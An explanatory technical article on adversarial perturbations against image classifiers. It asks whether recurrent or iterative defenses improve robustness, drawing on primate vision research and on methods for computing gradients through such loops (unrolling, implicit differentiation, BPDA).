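# Recurrent feedback and iterative inference as adversarial defenses for image classifiers

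## What is an adversarial perturbation, and what makes a classifier iterative?

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most classifiers are neural networks, which pass the pixel values through a series of layers to compute a score for each class, then choose the class with the highest score. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, within a stated size limit, that an attacker chooses in order to make the classifier err. Even a network that is very accurate on ordinary pictures can fail on pictures altered this way, though to a person they usually look the same as the originals.

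One large family of proposed defenses replaces the single pass through the layers with repeated computation on each image. Some of these classifiers feed the activity of later layers back to earlier ones. Others search for the class that best accounts for the image, clean the image before classifying it, settle into a stable state, or adjust their own parameters. It is still unclear whether the repetition makes these classifiers harder to fool or only harder to attack with standard tools.

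### The attacker's problem

Write x for the image, y for its correct class and f for the classifier. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each is 32 pixels wide and 32 high with three colour values per pixel, so x is a list of 3,072 numbers, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The attacker looks for a second list δ, to be added to the first, that solves this problem:

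maximize L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, with every entry of x + δ between 0 and 1.

The loss L is a number that grows as the classifier's scores move away from the correct class, y. It is usually the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier assigns to y. The attacker wants a wrong answer, but the answer switches from right to wrong all at once, so it can't be used to work out which way to change the pixels. The attacker uses the loss instead because it changes gradually. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one.

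Researchers mostly measure the size of the perturbation, ‖δ‖, in one of two ways. The ℓ∞ size is the largest absolute value of any entry in δ, so an ℓ∞ limit of ε lets every colour value change by up to ε at once. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a red value of 100 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108, a shift of up to about 3% of the full range. The ℓ2 size is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 0.5, the attacker can change one value by half its range and leave the rest alone, or change all 3,072 values by a little over 2/255 each. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public ranking of defended classifiers that uses both limits, along with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger and more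 varied photographs. Perturbations within these limits should not change an image's correct class.

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) use the term "threat model" for the assumptions about an attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes. They concede that mathematical limits on these changes match real threats poorly, but argue for keeping them because a classifier that fails under such a narrow limit will almost certainly fail under a more realistic one.

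### Why a failed attack proves little

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still gets right after an attack, and clean accuracy is the share it gets right without one. Ideally, robust accuracy would count only the images that the classifier gets right under every perturbation within the limit, but nobody can compute that share exactly for a large network. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means that no known method solves all cases in reasonable time.

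Researchers estimate a classifier's worst-case accuracy by running an attack and counting the images that are still classified correctly. Suppose the attack breaks 40 images out of 100. Some of the other 60 may have no harmful perturbation within the size limit, but on others the attack may have missed one. The measured 60% is therefore an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, and a better attack can only lower it. For one CIFAR-10 model, the designers reported 52.4% accuracy under attack. A standard set of attacks reduced this to 18.5%, and when Croce and colleagues ran one attack from that set on the same model with 30 random restarts instead of a single run, 7.4% remained. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) describe an asymmetry in which the attacker has to show only one way past a defense, while the defender has to show that there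 is none. A certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation within a stated size can change a given prediction, gives a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, though often one far below the true value.

### PGD, adversarial training and AutoAttack

Most attacks in this literature are variants of projected gradient descent (PGD). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the standard test. Under an ℓ∞ limit, PGD works as follows.

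1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Run the classifier and compute the loss. Then work backward through the layers to get the gradient, which gives for each colour value how fast the loss would rise if that value increased.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry of the gradient, and move each colour value by a fixed step α in that direction.
4. Pull back any value that has moved more than ε from the original or has left the valid range. This is the projection.
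5. Return to the second step, and stop after a set number of rounds.

Each round replaces x′ with Π(x′ + α · sign(∇L(f(x′), y))), where Π is the projection. The attack increases the loss, despite the word "descent" in its name. For example, a pixel might have a red value of 100, with a limit of 8 and a step of 2. If the random start puts the value at 103 and the sign is positive for three rounds, the value goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108.

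Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and reached nearly the same final loss every time. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, which was too optimistic as a guide to testing. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and its use of the cross-entropy loss. The gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero when a classifier is extremely confident, and multiplying a classifier's scores by a large constant can make it that confident without changing any of its answers.

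Adversarial training defends a classifier by training it on attacked images. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on each training image, with seven steps of size 2 and a limit of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, and then adjusted the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image instead of the original. The weights therefore minimize the same loss that the attack maximizes. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training, and 45.8% of images under a 20-step attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a mean robust accuracy of 53.44% for the 98 CIFAR-10 models, published between 2018 and 2024, that RobustBench lists with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Iterative defenses compete with these models, the best of which reaches 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% accuracy on clean images.

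RobustBench ranks its entries by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that Croce and Hein designed to need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls and resume from the best point so far. One of these uses the cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss built from a ratio of score differences, which doesn't change when the scores are rescaled. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. The last, Square Attack, ignores gradients and tries random changes, keeping those that help. An image counts as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under all four attacks. On one CIFAR-10 model, accuracy was 79.67% under the cross-entropy attack alone and 40.22% under the full set. Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models from published papers and got a lower robust accuracy than the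 papers reported for all but one, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them. For classifiers with a random component, they averaged each gradient over 20 runs and dropped FAB. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimal test for any new defense but did not claim it was the strongest attack possible. It is still used this way; *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, reports results under AutoAttack alongside PGD with 20 and 100 steps at 8/255.

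### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole defense, including its weights. If the defense draws random numbers as it runs, the attacker knows their distribution but not the draws themselves. Carlini and colleagues consider this the right assumption for testing, following the cryptographic principle that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except a replaceable key is public. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see the classifier's internals. Some black-box attacks, such as Square Attack, send images to the classifier and use the scores it returns, while others use only the predicted class.

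In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation entirely on a different model and then tries it on the target. This often works because networks trained on similar data tend to share weaknesses, but its success depends heavily on the source model. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 50.0% accuracy against seven-step PGD run on the network itself, 64.2% against perturbations from an independently trained copy, and 86.0% against perturbations from a copy with ordinary training. The last figure is barely below its accuracy on clean images. For an iterative defense, the obvious source is the static model inside it, if there is one, because that model has no loop to interfere with computing the perturbation.

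An adaptive attack is designed for the specific defense being tested. Carlini (2018), in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, explains the need for it with a toy cipher that shifts every letter by 13 places. Someone breaks it by shifting the letters back, and the inventor responds by changing the shift to 14. The old attack now fails, but the cipher is as weak as before.

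### Static and iterative classifiers

A static model computes its answer in one fixed forward pass, using the same layers and weights for every image. An iterative classifier repeatedly updates a state s using the image x, s → g(s, x), either for a set number of rounds or until s stops changing, and reads the answer off the final state. The distinction is partly a matter of convention because, as Athalye and colleagues point out, one can write out every round as a further layer, which is called unrolling, and get a single very deep network. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) measured up to hundreds of times the computation of the static model, and an attacker who wants gradients through the whole process has to repeat that computation at every step of the attack.

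Iterative defenses differ most in what they change as they run. Many change the network's internal activity while holding the image and the weights fixed. In generative feedback, for example, later layers send back a reconstruction of the earlier layers' activity. In lateral recurrence, units within the same layer act on one another over time. An equilibrium network applies a layer repeatedly until its output reaches a fixed point.

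A generative classifier contains a model of how images of each class arise. For each class, it repeatedly adjusts a hidden description to find the one whose generated picture is closest to the input image. It then chooses the class with the closest match.

Input purification changes the image to try to remove the perturbation before passing it to an ordinary classifier. It may apply many small denoising steps or search for the nearest image that a generative model can produce.

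Finally, a defense may change the network's parameters, such as the statistics it uses to normalize its activity. Some of these defenses adapt to a whole batch of test images together, so the answer for one image depends on the others. The threat model must then specify whether the attacker controls one image or all of them.

Croce and colleagues classify defenses more coarsely in their 2022 study. Both schemes use input purification for defenses that alter the input, but theirs groups defenses that alter parameters, activations or other internal state into a single category, model adaptation. This category also includes networks whose layers are defined by an equation to be solved. Generative classifiers fit neither category well, because their search changes only a candidate description, not the picture or the weights.

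RobustBench excludes defenses that run an optimization loop for each image. Croce and colleagues set this rule when they created the ranking because computing gradients through such a loop is very difficult or requires an extreme amount of computation, and no standard attack had proved reliable across the different designs. The designers of iterative defenses have therefore mostly measured robust accuracy themselves. A high figure may reflect real robustness, meaning that few images have a harmful perturbation within the limit, or gradient masking, meaning that such perturbations exist but the model's gradients are useless for finding them. A gradient-based attack can yield the same accuracy in both cases. Breaking one defense also does not show that all related defenses fail. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), a tutorial on attacking published defenses, includes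 the caveat that some versions of the same techniques may well improve robustness, provided that a strong adaptive evaluation backs the claim.

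## Does recurrence help brains and networks recognize degraded images?

Much of the interest in iterative classifiers comes from neuroscience. People and monkeys recognize objects through the ventral stream, a chain of brain areas from the primary visual cortex to the inferior temporal (IT) cortex. Researchers often compare this chain to the layers of an image classifier, but most classifiers lack many of its connections. *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition* (2025) notes that every forward connection in the stream has at least one counterpart that does not run forward. Some lead back from later areas to earlier ones, and others link neurons within one area. These connections are called recurrent because they let activity return to where it came from and change the activity there. If recurrence helps primates recognize objects that are half hidden or faint,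 it might also help a network resist adversarial perturbations.

### Timing and masking in primates

Recurrent signals reach a neuron later than the first wave of forward signals, so the brain should take longer to recognize images that depend on them. To find such images, Kar and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical to the ventral stream's execution*, looked for pictures that primates recognize and a feedforward network does not. They showed 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object to 88 people and two macaque monkeys. Each picture appeared for 100 milliseconds, then the viewer chose between two objects. They compared the primates with AlexNet, an eight-layer classifier without recurrence. They measured accuracy with d′, which is 0 for guessing and rises as a viewer tells the objects apart more reliably. The primates beat AlexNet by at least 1.5 units of d′ on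 266 "challenge" images, and the primates and AlexNet differed by at most 0.4 on 149 "control" images.

The researchers used electrodes to record activity at 424 sites in the monkeys' IT cortex. For each 10 ms window, they trained a simple decoder to identify the object from this activity, then noted when the decoder became as accurate as the monkeys. The median time was 115 ms after the picture appeared for control images and 145 ms for challenge images. The neurons started responding to both sets at almost the same time (the difference was 0.17 ms), so the extra 30 ms did not come from a late start. A delay of about 24 ms remained after the researchers equalized low-level image properties such as intensity. AlexNet's activity accounted for 44.3% of the explainable variation in the IT response between 90 and 110 ms, but for less than 20% later, when the decoder matched the monkeys' accuracy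 on many challenge images.

Other evidence comes from backward masking, in which a meaningless pattern replaces a picture soon after the picture appears. The mask is usually thought to disrupt recurrent processing but not the first forward wave of activity. When Kar and colleagues masked pictures after 67 ms, accuracy was 0.81 d′ units lower on the challenge images than on the control images. The gap disappeared when the mask came after 267 ms.

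Masking has a similar effect on objects that are only partly visible. In *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion*, Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues (2018) showed 21 people fragments of objects from five categories for 25 to 150 ms. Without a mask, participants chose the right category 80% of the time when about 35% of the object was visible and 59% of the time when about 10% was visible, compared with 20% for guessing. A mask sharply reduced accuracy on fragments at viewing times up to 100 ms, but affected whole objects only at the shortest times. In epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains, category signals came later for fragments than for whole objects. Fragments with longer delays tended to be more sensitive to masking, though the correlation was weak (r = 0.37) and the two measurements came from different people.

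In *The Limits of Feedforward Vision*, Wyatte, Curran and O'Reilly (2012) tested faint pictures as well as occluded ones, and analysed the answers of 16 people who saw each picture for 100 ms. The mask impaired recognition more for heavily occluded pictures than for nearly clear ones, but the statistical evidence for this was modest (p = 0.03). The evidence was much stronger for pictures with a quarter of their original contrast (p < 0.001).

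In *Beyond core object recognition*, Rajaei, Mohsenzadeh and colleagues (2019) measured how much covering part of an object delays the brain's response to it. They recorded 15 people with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. Each picture appeared for 34 ms. When the objects were uncovered, a decoder could tell them apart from 79 ms onward and was most accurate at 139 ms. When black circles covered 60% of the object, these times rose to 123 ms and 199 ms. A mask made no significant difference to the decoding of uncovered objects, but with 60% covered, it kept decoding accuracy from rising significantly above chance.

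These experiments show that degraded images need more processing time, which fits recurrence but does not prove it. The mask may interrupt recurrence, but it may also suppress the forward signal directly. *A computational investigation of feedforward and feedback processing in metacontrast backward masking* (Silverstein, 2015) describes a computer model in which both effects can contribute. Switching off a brain area gives more direct evidence. Neuroscience News' *Neural Pathway Crucial to Successful Rapid Object Recognition in Primates* covers an experiment in which Kar and DiCarlo temporarily inactivated part of the prefrontal cortex in monkeys. Recognition declined more for the images that IT cortex solves late.

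Recent work has mostly added detail about where and when recurrence acts. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* (2025) used electrical recordings from 31 people and brain scans from 27. It found that recurrent activity changes the early visual cortex first and then an object-selective area. In *Predictive Coding inspired convolutional networks can capture the neural dynamics*, Guo, Choksi and colleagues (2026) compared the activity of a standard network, with and without added feedback, to electrical recordings from 34 people. Feedback moderately improved the match, most clearly for challenge images between 0.17 and 0.22 seconds after they appeared.

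### How lateral connections work in a network

In an ordinary convolutional layer, each unit computes a weighted sum of the activity in a small patch of the layer below, and the same grid of weights serves every position in the image. Lateral recurrence adds another weighted sum, taken over the layer's own activity one time step earlier. Spoerer, McClure and Kriegeskorte (2017), in *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks*, used this update:

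z(t) = W_forward ∗ h_below(t) + W_lateral ∗ h(t − 1) + b

h(t) = N(max(0, z(t)))

h(t) is the layer's activity at step t, h_below(t) is the activity of the layer below, ∗ is convolution, and b is a constant for each feature. The maximum sets negative values to zero. N scales a unit down when units for other features are active at the same position. At the first step there is no earlier activity, so the lateral term is zero and the layer behaves like one without recurrence.

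The repeated sum spreads information between neighbouring units in a layer. With 3 × 3 grids of weights, a unit in the first layer initially depends on a 3 × 3 patch of pixels. Each further step adds input from its neighbours, whose patches extend one pixel further out, so the unit's patch grows to 5 × 5, 7 × 7 and, at the fourth step, 9 × 9. A unit centred on a hidden part of a digit can therefore use visible parts nearby without any additional weights.

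Spoerer and colleagues compared recurrent networks that ran for four steps with feedforward networks that ran once. All the networks had two convolutional layers. Some of the recurrent networks had lateral connections, some had top-down connections from the second layer to the first, and some had both. One task was to name a digit under "debris" (scattered fragments of other digits). Another was to name every digit in an overlapping pile of three to five. The third was to name handwritten digits with random noise added to each pixel. The table gives the error rates for the hardest version of each task.

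| Network | Weights | 50 fragments of debris | Five overlapping digits | Strongest noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 9,898 | 75.63% | 19.57% | 39.04% |
| Feedforward, twice the features | 38,218 | 68.49% | 16.50% | 35.15% |
| Feedforward, 5 × 5 grids | 26,794 | 29.58% | 13.97% | 17.44% |
| Top-down | 19,114 | 17.01% | 15.80% | 8.69% |
| Lateral | 28,330 | 11.13% | 12.31% | 11.51% |
| Lateral and top-down | 37,546 | 9.32% | 11.50% | 8.85% |

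Under heavy debris, networks with lateral connections had well under half the error of the best feedforward network, which had nearly as many weights. Recurrence also helped with noise. The researchers had expected no benefit there, because the best filter for detecting a simple feature stays the best when independent noise is added to every pixel. The advantage was smaller for overlapping digits, where the feedforward network with 5 × 5 grids beat the top-down network. Most of the networks lost accuracy at a similar rate as the number of digits grew.

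### Recurrence or depth?

The feedforward controls had roughly as many weights as the recurrent networks but were not matched in depth. They processed the image once, while the recurrent networks had four steps to transform it. In a later study from the same group, *Recurrent neural networks can explain flexible trading of speed and accuracy*, Spoerer, Kietzmann and colleagues (2020) found that recurrent networks also outperform feedforward ones on natural photographs, again with controls matched in number of weights. A recurrent network can also stop as soon as its confidence passes a threshold, so easy images take fewer steps.

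Kang, Midler and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away*, separated the effect of recurrence from that of depth. They trained 23 network designs to classify both items in images where one item of clothing or bag covered 50 to 75% of another. Recurrent networks beat feedforward networks with the same number of layers, and more time steps improved their accuracy. But a feedforward network with twelve convolutional layers outperformed most of the recurrent designs and came close to the best one. Accuracy rose with computational depth (the largest number of successive weighted sums and nonlinearities between input and output), whether that depth came from layers or time steps. The number of weights predicted accuracy only weakly. Forcing some layers of the deep feedforward network to share weights, as a recurrent network does across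 time, made it slightly less accurate.

Earlier comparisons between models have the same weakness. Rajaei and colleagues' recurrent model reached human accuracy on occluded objects, while AlexNet did not. But they made their model by rewriting a 152-layer feedforward ResNet as five layers with recurrent connections, whereas AlexNet has eight layers. They acknowledged that a much deeper feedforward network might do as well. Brain recordings support this possibility, since Kar and colleagues found that feedforward networks with more than 20 layers predicted the late IT response better than networks with eight.

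Recurrence did make one difference that depth alone did not. Kang and colleagues found that nearly all their recurrent networks recognized the hidden object better when they first had to name the object covering it. They call this explaining away, meaning that a network can attribute missing and altered features to the covering object once it has identified that object. Ordinary feedforward networks, which named both objects at once, did slightly worse on the hidden object than when they named only that object. But feedforward networks made to name the covering object at an earlier layer also benefited. People seem to benefit similarly. The 41 participants identified the hidden object 76.5% of the time after seeing the covering object by itself, compared with 72.5% after seeing an unrelated object. Each participant did both kinds of trial.

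Recurrence therefore seems to give mostly the same advantage on degraded images as a deeper network, but with fewer weights. Deep static networks already have that advantage, and adversarial perturbations still fool them.

### Why an adversarial image is a different test

Noise, debris and occlusion don't depend on the classifier f, so accuracy on degraded images is the probability that f(x + δ) = y when the perturbation δ comes from a distribution unrelated to f. An attacker chooses δ after studying f, so robust accuracy requires the right answer for every δ within the limit. A classifier can therefore be very accurate on degraded images and still have a robust accuracy of zero.

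An adversarial perturbation can affect a classifier far more than random noise of the same ℓ∞ size. For example, a classifier might multiply each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by either +1 or −1, add the results, and choose between two classes according to whether the total is positive. If noise moves every value up or down by 8/255 at random, most of the changes cancel, and the total typically shifts by about √3,072 × 8/255, or 1.7. An attacker who knows the weights can move every value by the same amount in the harmful direction and shift the total by 3,072 × 8/255, or 96, which is about 55 times as much.

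Measurements on real networks also show that robustness to adversarial attacks does not guarantee robustness to image corruptions, or the reverse. *Empirical Advocacy of Bio-inspired Models for Robust Image Recognition* (Machiraju, Choung and colleagues, 2022) compares the same static network after ordinary training and after adversarial training at 8/255. Adversarial training raised accuracy on images with random Gaussian noise from 42.77% to 79.67%, but lowered accuracy on images with artificial fog from 80.06% to 56.83%. A network with generative feedback had higher average accuracy on such corruptions than adversarially trained versions of its base network, but lower accuracy under attacks at 4/255 and 8/255.

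Kar and colleagues chose the challenge images in the monkey experiments because AlexNet got them wrong and the monkeys got them right. Like adversarial images, they were picked for the errors they cause, but this selection guarantees that the recurrent system, here the monkey's brain, does well on them. An attacker would search for images on which that system fails. The procedure resembles running a transfer attack from a static model and reporting only the images where the transfer failed.

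The mechanisms that repair degraded images could also help an attacker. Tang and colleagues added recurrent connections to the last hidden layer of AlexNet and set their weights to make the activity for each whole object a stable state, or attractor. When the network was shown a fragment, repeated updates moved its activity toward the stored pattern for a whole object, and accuracy rose to 57%. This works when the initial activity is on the right side of the boundary between attractors. If a perturbation pushes it across that boundary, the same updates will move it toward the wrong object and remove any sign that the input was ambiguous. The feedback in the model that Wyatte and colleagues used carries a similar risk, because it strengthens whatever interpretation the higher areas have formed.

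An experiment by Kang and colleagues gives some support to this concern. After a network's first time step, the researchers replaced its internal activity with activity from an image that had the same hidden object but a different object in front. Recognition of the hidden object became significantly worse, although the input image had not changed, so later steps evidently depend on the results of earlier ones. The researchers inserted this activity directly and did not look for small pixel changes that would produce it, so the experiment shows a route for an attack but not how easily an attacker could use it.

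The refolded ResNet's human-level accuracy under 60% and 80% occlusion is no reason to expect adversarial robustness. Rewriting a feedforward network in recurrent form doesn't change its outputs or gradients, so any perturbation that fools the 152-layer version also fools the five-layer version. The network also had ordinary ImageNet training, which generally leaves classifiers open to attack.

Lateral connections do not necessarily make gradients harder to obtain either. Spoerer and colleagues trained their networks by computing gradients backward through all four time steps, and an attacker can continue the same calculation back to the pixels. The attractor network, however, first rounds each unit's activity to one of two values. A small change in the input usually doesn't change the rounded values, so the gradient through this step is zero almost everywhere. PGD would then fail because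 of gradient masking.

### Adversarial images and people with little time

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) reports a human experiment with adversarial perturbations computed on neural networks. The perturbations misled people who saw the altered images very briefly. According to Machiraju and colleagues, people with too little time for feedback processing were more susceptible than people without that constraint, and this result helped inspire classifiers with feedback.

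This evidence comes closest, of all the evidence from people and monkeys, to the case that matters for a defense, but the perturbations were still a transfer attack, computed on networks and shown to people. In monkeys, feedforward networks predict the early response of IT cortex much better than the late one. Perturbations computed on such networks should therefore transfer better to the early response, and people with more time could recover from them even if their late processing had weaknesses of its own. More time also lets people do more than recurrent processing within a single glance, such as moving their eyes to another part of the picture.

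Shortening the viewing time may not isolate feedforward processing. *Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes* (2018) found that with shorter viewing times, the first wave of activity peaked earlier but category information emerged later. The researchers took the delay as a sign of additional recurrent processing. If so, people who see an image only briefly still use recurrence, but with a poorer signal.

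A white-box attacker can compute gradients through every recurrent step of an artificial network. No one can do this with a person's visual system, so an experiment like this cannot show how well the whole recurrent process would withstand such an attack.

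## How does an attacker compute gradients through an iterative classifier?

PGD needs a gradient at every step, and a static model can supply it with one backward pass through the layers (backpropagation). An iterative classifier also contains a loop, and the pixels affect the loop's final state through every round. An attacker can differentiate the whole loop or only its end point, replace the loop with something simpler, or search without gradients.

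### Backpropagation through every round

Suppose the classifier updates its state T times by s_{t+1} = g(s_t, x), and the loss depends on the final state s_T. A small change in the image affects each new state directly and also through the previous state, so

ds_{t+1}/dx = B_t · ds_t/dx + C_t.

B_t is the Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives) of g with respect to the state at round t, and C_t is the Jacobian with respect to the image. Applying this rule T times gives

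ds_T/dx = B_{T−1} ··· B_0 · ds_0/dx + Σ_t B_{T−1} ··· B_{t+1} · C_t.

A loop with a single pixel value x shows how the formula works. The loop looks for the number z that minimizes ½(x − z)² + ½z². The first term keeps z close to x, and the second pulls it toward zero. The slope with respect to z is 2z − x, so a gradient step of size 0.1 replaces z with z − 0.1(2z − x), which equals 0.8z + 0.1x. In every round, then, B is 0.8 and C is 0.1. Starting from z = 0, the derivative after T steps is

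dz/dx = 0.1 · (1 + 0.8 + … + 0.8^{T−1}) = ½(1 − 0.8^T).

The derivative of z with respect to x is 0.10 after one step, 0.336 after five and 0.494 after 20. The exact minimizer, z = x/2, has a derivative of 0.5.

If the defense really stops after five steps, 0.336 is the correct derivative. It is an error only if the attacker unrolls five steps of a loop that runs for longer. Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs (2026), in *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling*, analysed this kind of error for loops in which each round shrinks the distance between any two states by at least a factor ρ < 1. They measured the error against the derivative of the exact solution and showed that after k rounds it is at most

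ρ^k · (initial derivative error) + k · ρ^{k−1} · Γ · (initial distance from the solution),

where Γ depends on how quickly the Jacobians change with the state. The second term can grow before it shrinks. With ρ = 0.9, for example, k · ρ^{k−1} rises from 1 to about 3.9 near the tenth round. Scieur, Gidel and colleagues (2022), in *The Curse of Unrolling*, had found the same effect in gradient descent on quadratic problems, where larger steps reach the solution sooner but can make the derivative worse for longer at the start. An attacker who unrolls a shortened loop to save computation may therefore get a worse gradient from ten rounds than from two. In the one-pixel loop the Jacobians never change, so Γ is zero and every extra round helps.

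### Memory and long products

Backpropagation starts at the loss and carries a single vector back through the rounds, so one backward sweep gives the derivative for every pixel. It uses stored states from the forward run, so its memory use grows in proportion to T. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports memory figures for a diffusion model, a network that removes noise from an image in many small steps. The model takes up 2 GB, but tracking the computation through five denoising steps takes up to 25 GB.

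Gradient checkpointing saves memory by storing only some of the states and recomputing the rest. For a loop of 100 rounds, the attacker might save every tenth state, then recompute the states in between, ten at a time, during the backward sweep. This requires room for about 20 states instead of 100 and adds roughly one extra forward run. The gradient is the same as it would be without checkpointing. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) used checkpointing to get exact gradients through a whole purification process and the classifier that follows it. *DiffAttack* (2023) also saves memory by running forward and backward one segment at a time.

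Checkpointing doesn't stop the gradient from vanishing or exploding. If every round multiplies the derivative by 0.8, 100 rounds multiply it by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. If the factor is 1.2, the result is about 8 × 10⁷. PGD uses only the sign of each entry, so it could tolerate a gradient that shrank evenly. But a real Jacobian shrinks some directions much more than others, and rounding errors can swamp what is left of the gradient.

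How much this matters depends on where the image enters the loop. If every round uses the image again, as in the one-pixel example, the last few terms of the sum contain few Jacobians, so they stay large enough to be useful. In many purification defenses, the image is only the starting state, so s_0 = x, every C_t is zero, and the gradient is the full product B_{T−1} ··· B_0.

Mehmood and colleagues recommend differentiating only the last few rounds to save memory and avoid the early growth in error. An attacker can do this only if those rounds still use the image. For 20 steps of the one-pixel loop, differentiating the last five gives a gradient of 0.336 instead of 0.494, which still has the right sign. In a purifier that uses the image only once, at the start, leaving out the early rounds removes the only path back to the pixels, so the gradient is zero.

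Sometimes the attacker can avoid differentiating through the loop by searching over different variables, which Athalye and colleagues call reparameterization. Suppose a purifier q moves any image to a nearby one that a generative model could have produced. The attacker writes the image as x = h(v), where h produces only images that the purifier leaves unchanged, so q(h(v)) = h(v). The gradient with respect to v then passes through h and the classifier but not through the loop. The method depends on how closely that equation holds, and a real purifier that stops early or gets stuck may change the image anyway.

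### Differentiation at a fixed point

If the loop settles, its final state s* satisfies s* = g(s*, x). Differentiating both sides gives ds*/dx = B · ds*/dx + C, and therefore

ds*/dx = (I − B)⁻¹ C,

with both Jacobians taken at s* and I the identity matrix. For the one-pixel loop this is 0.1/(1 − 0.8), or 0.5. The attacker does not need to invert the matrix. Repeating u ← Bᵀu + ∂L/∂s until u stops changing gives a vector u, and Cᵀu is the gradient for the pixels. This is implicit differentiation. It needs only the final state, so its memory use doesn't depend on how many rounds the classifier ran.

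The formula is wrong if the classifier stops before it settles. After five steps of the one-pixel loop, the formula still gives 0.5, although the true derivative is 0.336. *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models* (Yang, Pang and Liu, 2023) reports a much more serious case in an equilibrium network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 using implicit gradients. The network ran for only eight rounds, and applying its layer again still changed the state by more than 75% of its size. It classified 78.24% of clean images correctly, and a ten-step PGD attack using the implicit gradient raised its accuracy to 79.97%. Running the attack for 1,000 steps made no real difference. When the researchers instead backpropagated through a few extra rounds added after the final state, accuracy fell to 37.07%. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 5.95%.

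For defenses based on differential equations, an attacker can use a related technique, the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation backward, without storing the intermediate states. The gradient is exact in theory, but Lee and Kim (2023) point out in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* that in practice it depends on the accuracy of the numerical solver. One defense had 57.76% robust accuracy when attacked with the adjoint gradient and 49.28% when attacked with direct backpropagation.

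### Three kinds of obfuscated gradients

The equilibrium network is an example of gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking caused by a defense's design, and describe three kinds.

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or incorrect. A defense can cause them with a step that has no useful derivative, such as rounding, or through numerical errors.
- **Stochastic gradients** vary from run to run because the defense draws random numbers.
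- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from very long computations, including unrolled loops.

A purifier that adds random noise, runs for 100 rounds and rounds off the result would have all three.

To find out how common the problem was, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference. All nine were claimed to be robust to white-box attacks, but none had a certificate of robustness. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these completely and one partially. The other two used adversarial training, and the attacks did not lower their accuracy below the reported figures.

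### A simpler function for the backward pass

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) is the standard answer to shattered gradients. The attacker runs the real defense forward, but replaces the difficult part with a similar differentiable function when working backward. If q(x) is the cleaned image, its output usually looks much like its input, so the simplest replacement is the identity function, whose derivative is 1. The attacker cleans the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image, and applies that gradient to the original:

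∇_x L(f(q(x)), y) ≈ ∇L(f(x′), y), evaluated at x′ = q(x).

This costs one run of the defense and one backward pass through the classifier, with no need to store the loop's states.

Other defenses need their own replacements. Thermometer encoding, one of the ICLR 2018 defenses, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. As with any rounding step, the true derivative is zero almost everywhere, so Athalye and colleagues replaced the jumps with ramps on the backward pass. With pixel changes limited to 0.031 (about 8/255), the designers' own attack had left a network without adversarial training at 50% accuracy, and BPDA reduced this to 0%. The forward pass must still use the original defense, because when Athalye and colleagues used the replacement in both directions against some defenses, the attack became many times weaker or failed entirely.

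For the one-pixel loop, the identity gives a derivative of 1 instead of 0.5. This makes no difference to PGD under an ℓ∞ limit, which uses only the gradient's sign. With more pixels, the identity can give the wrong gradient direction.

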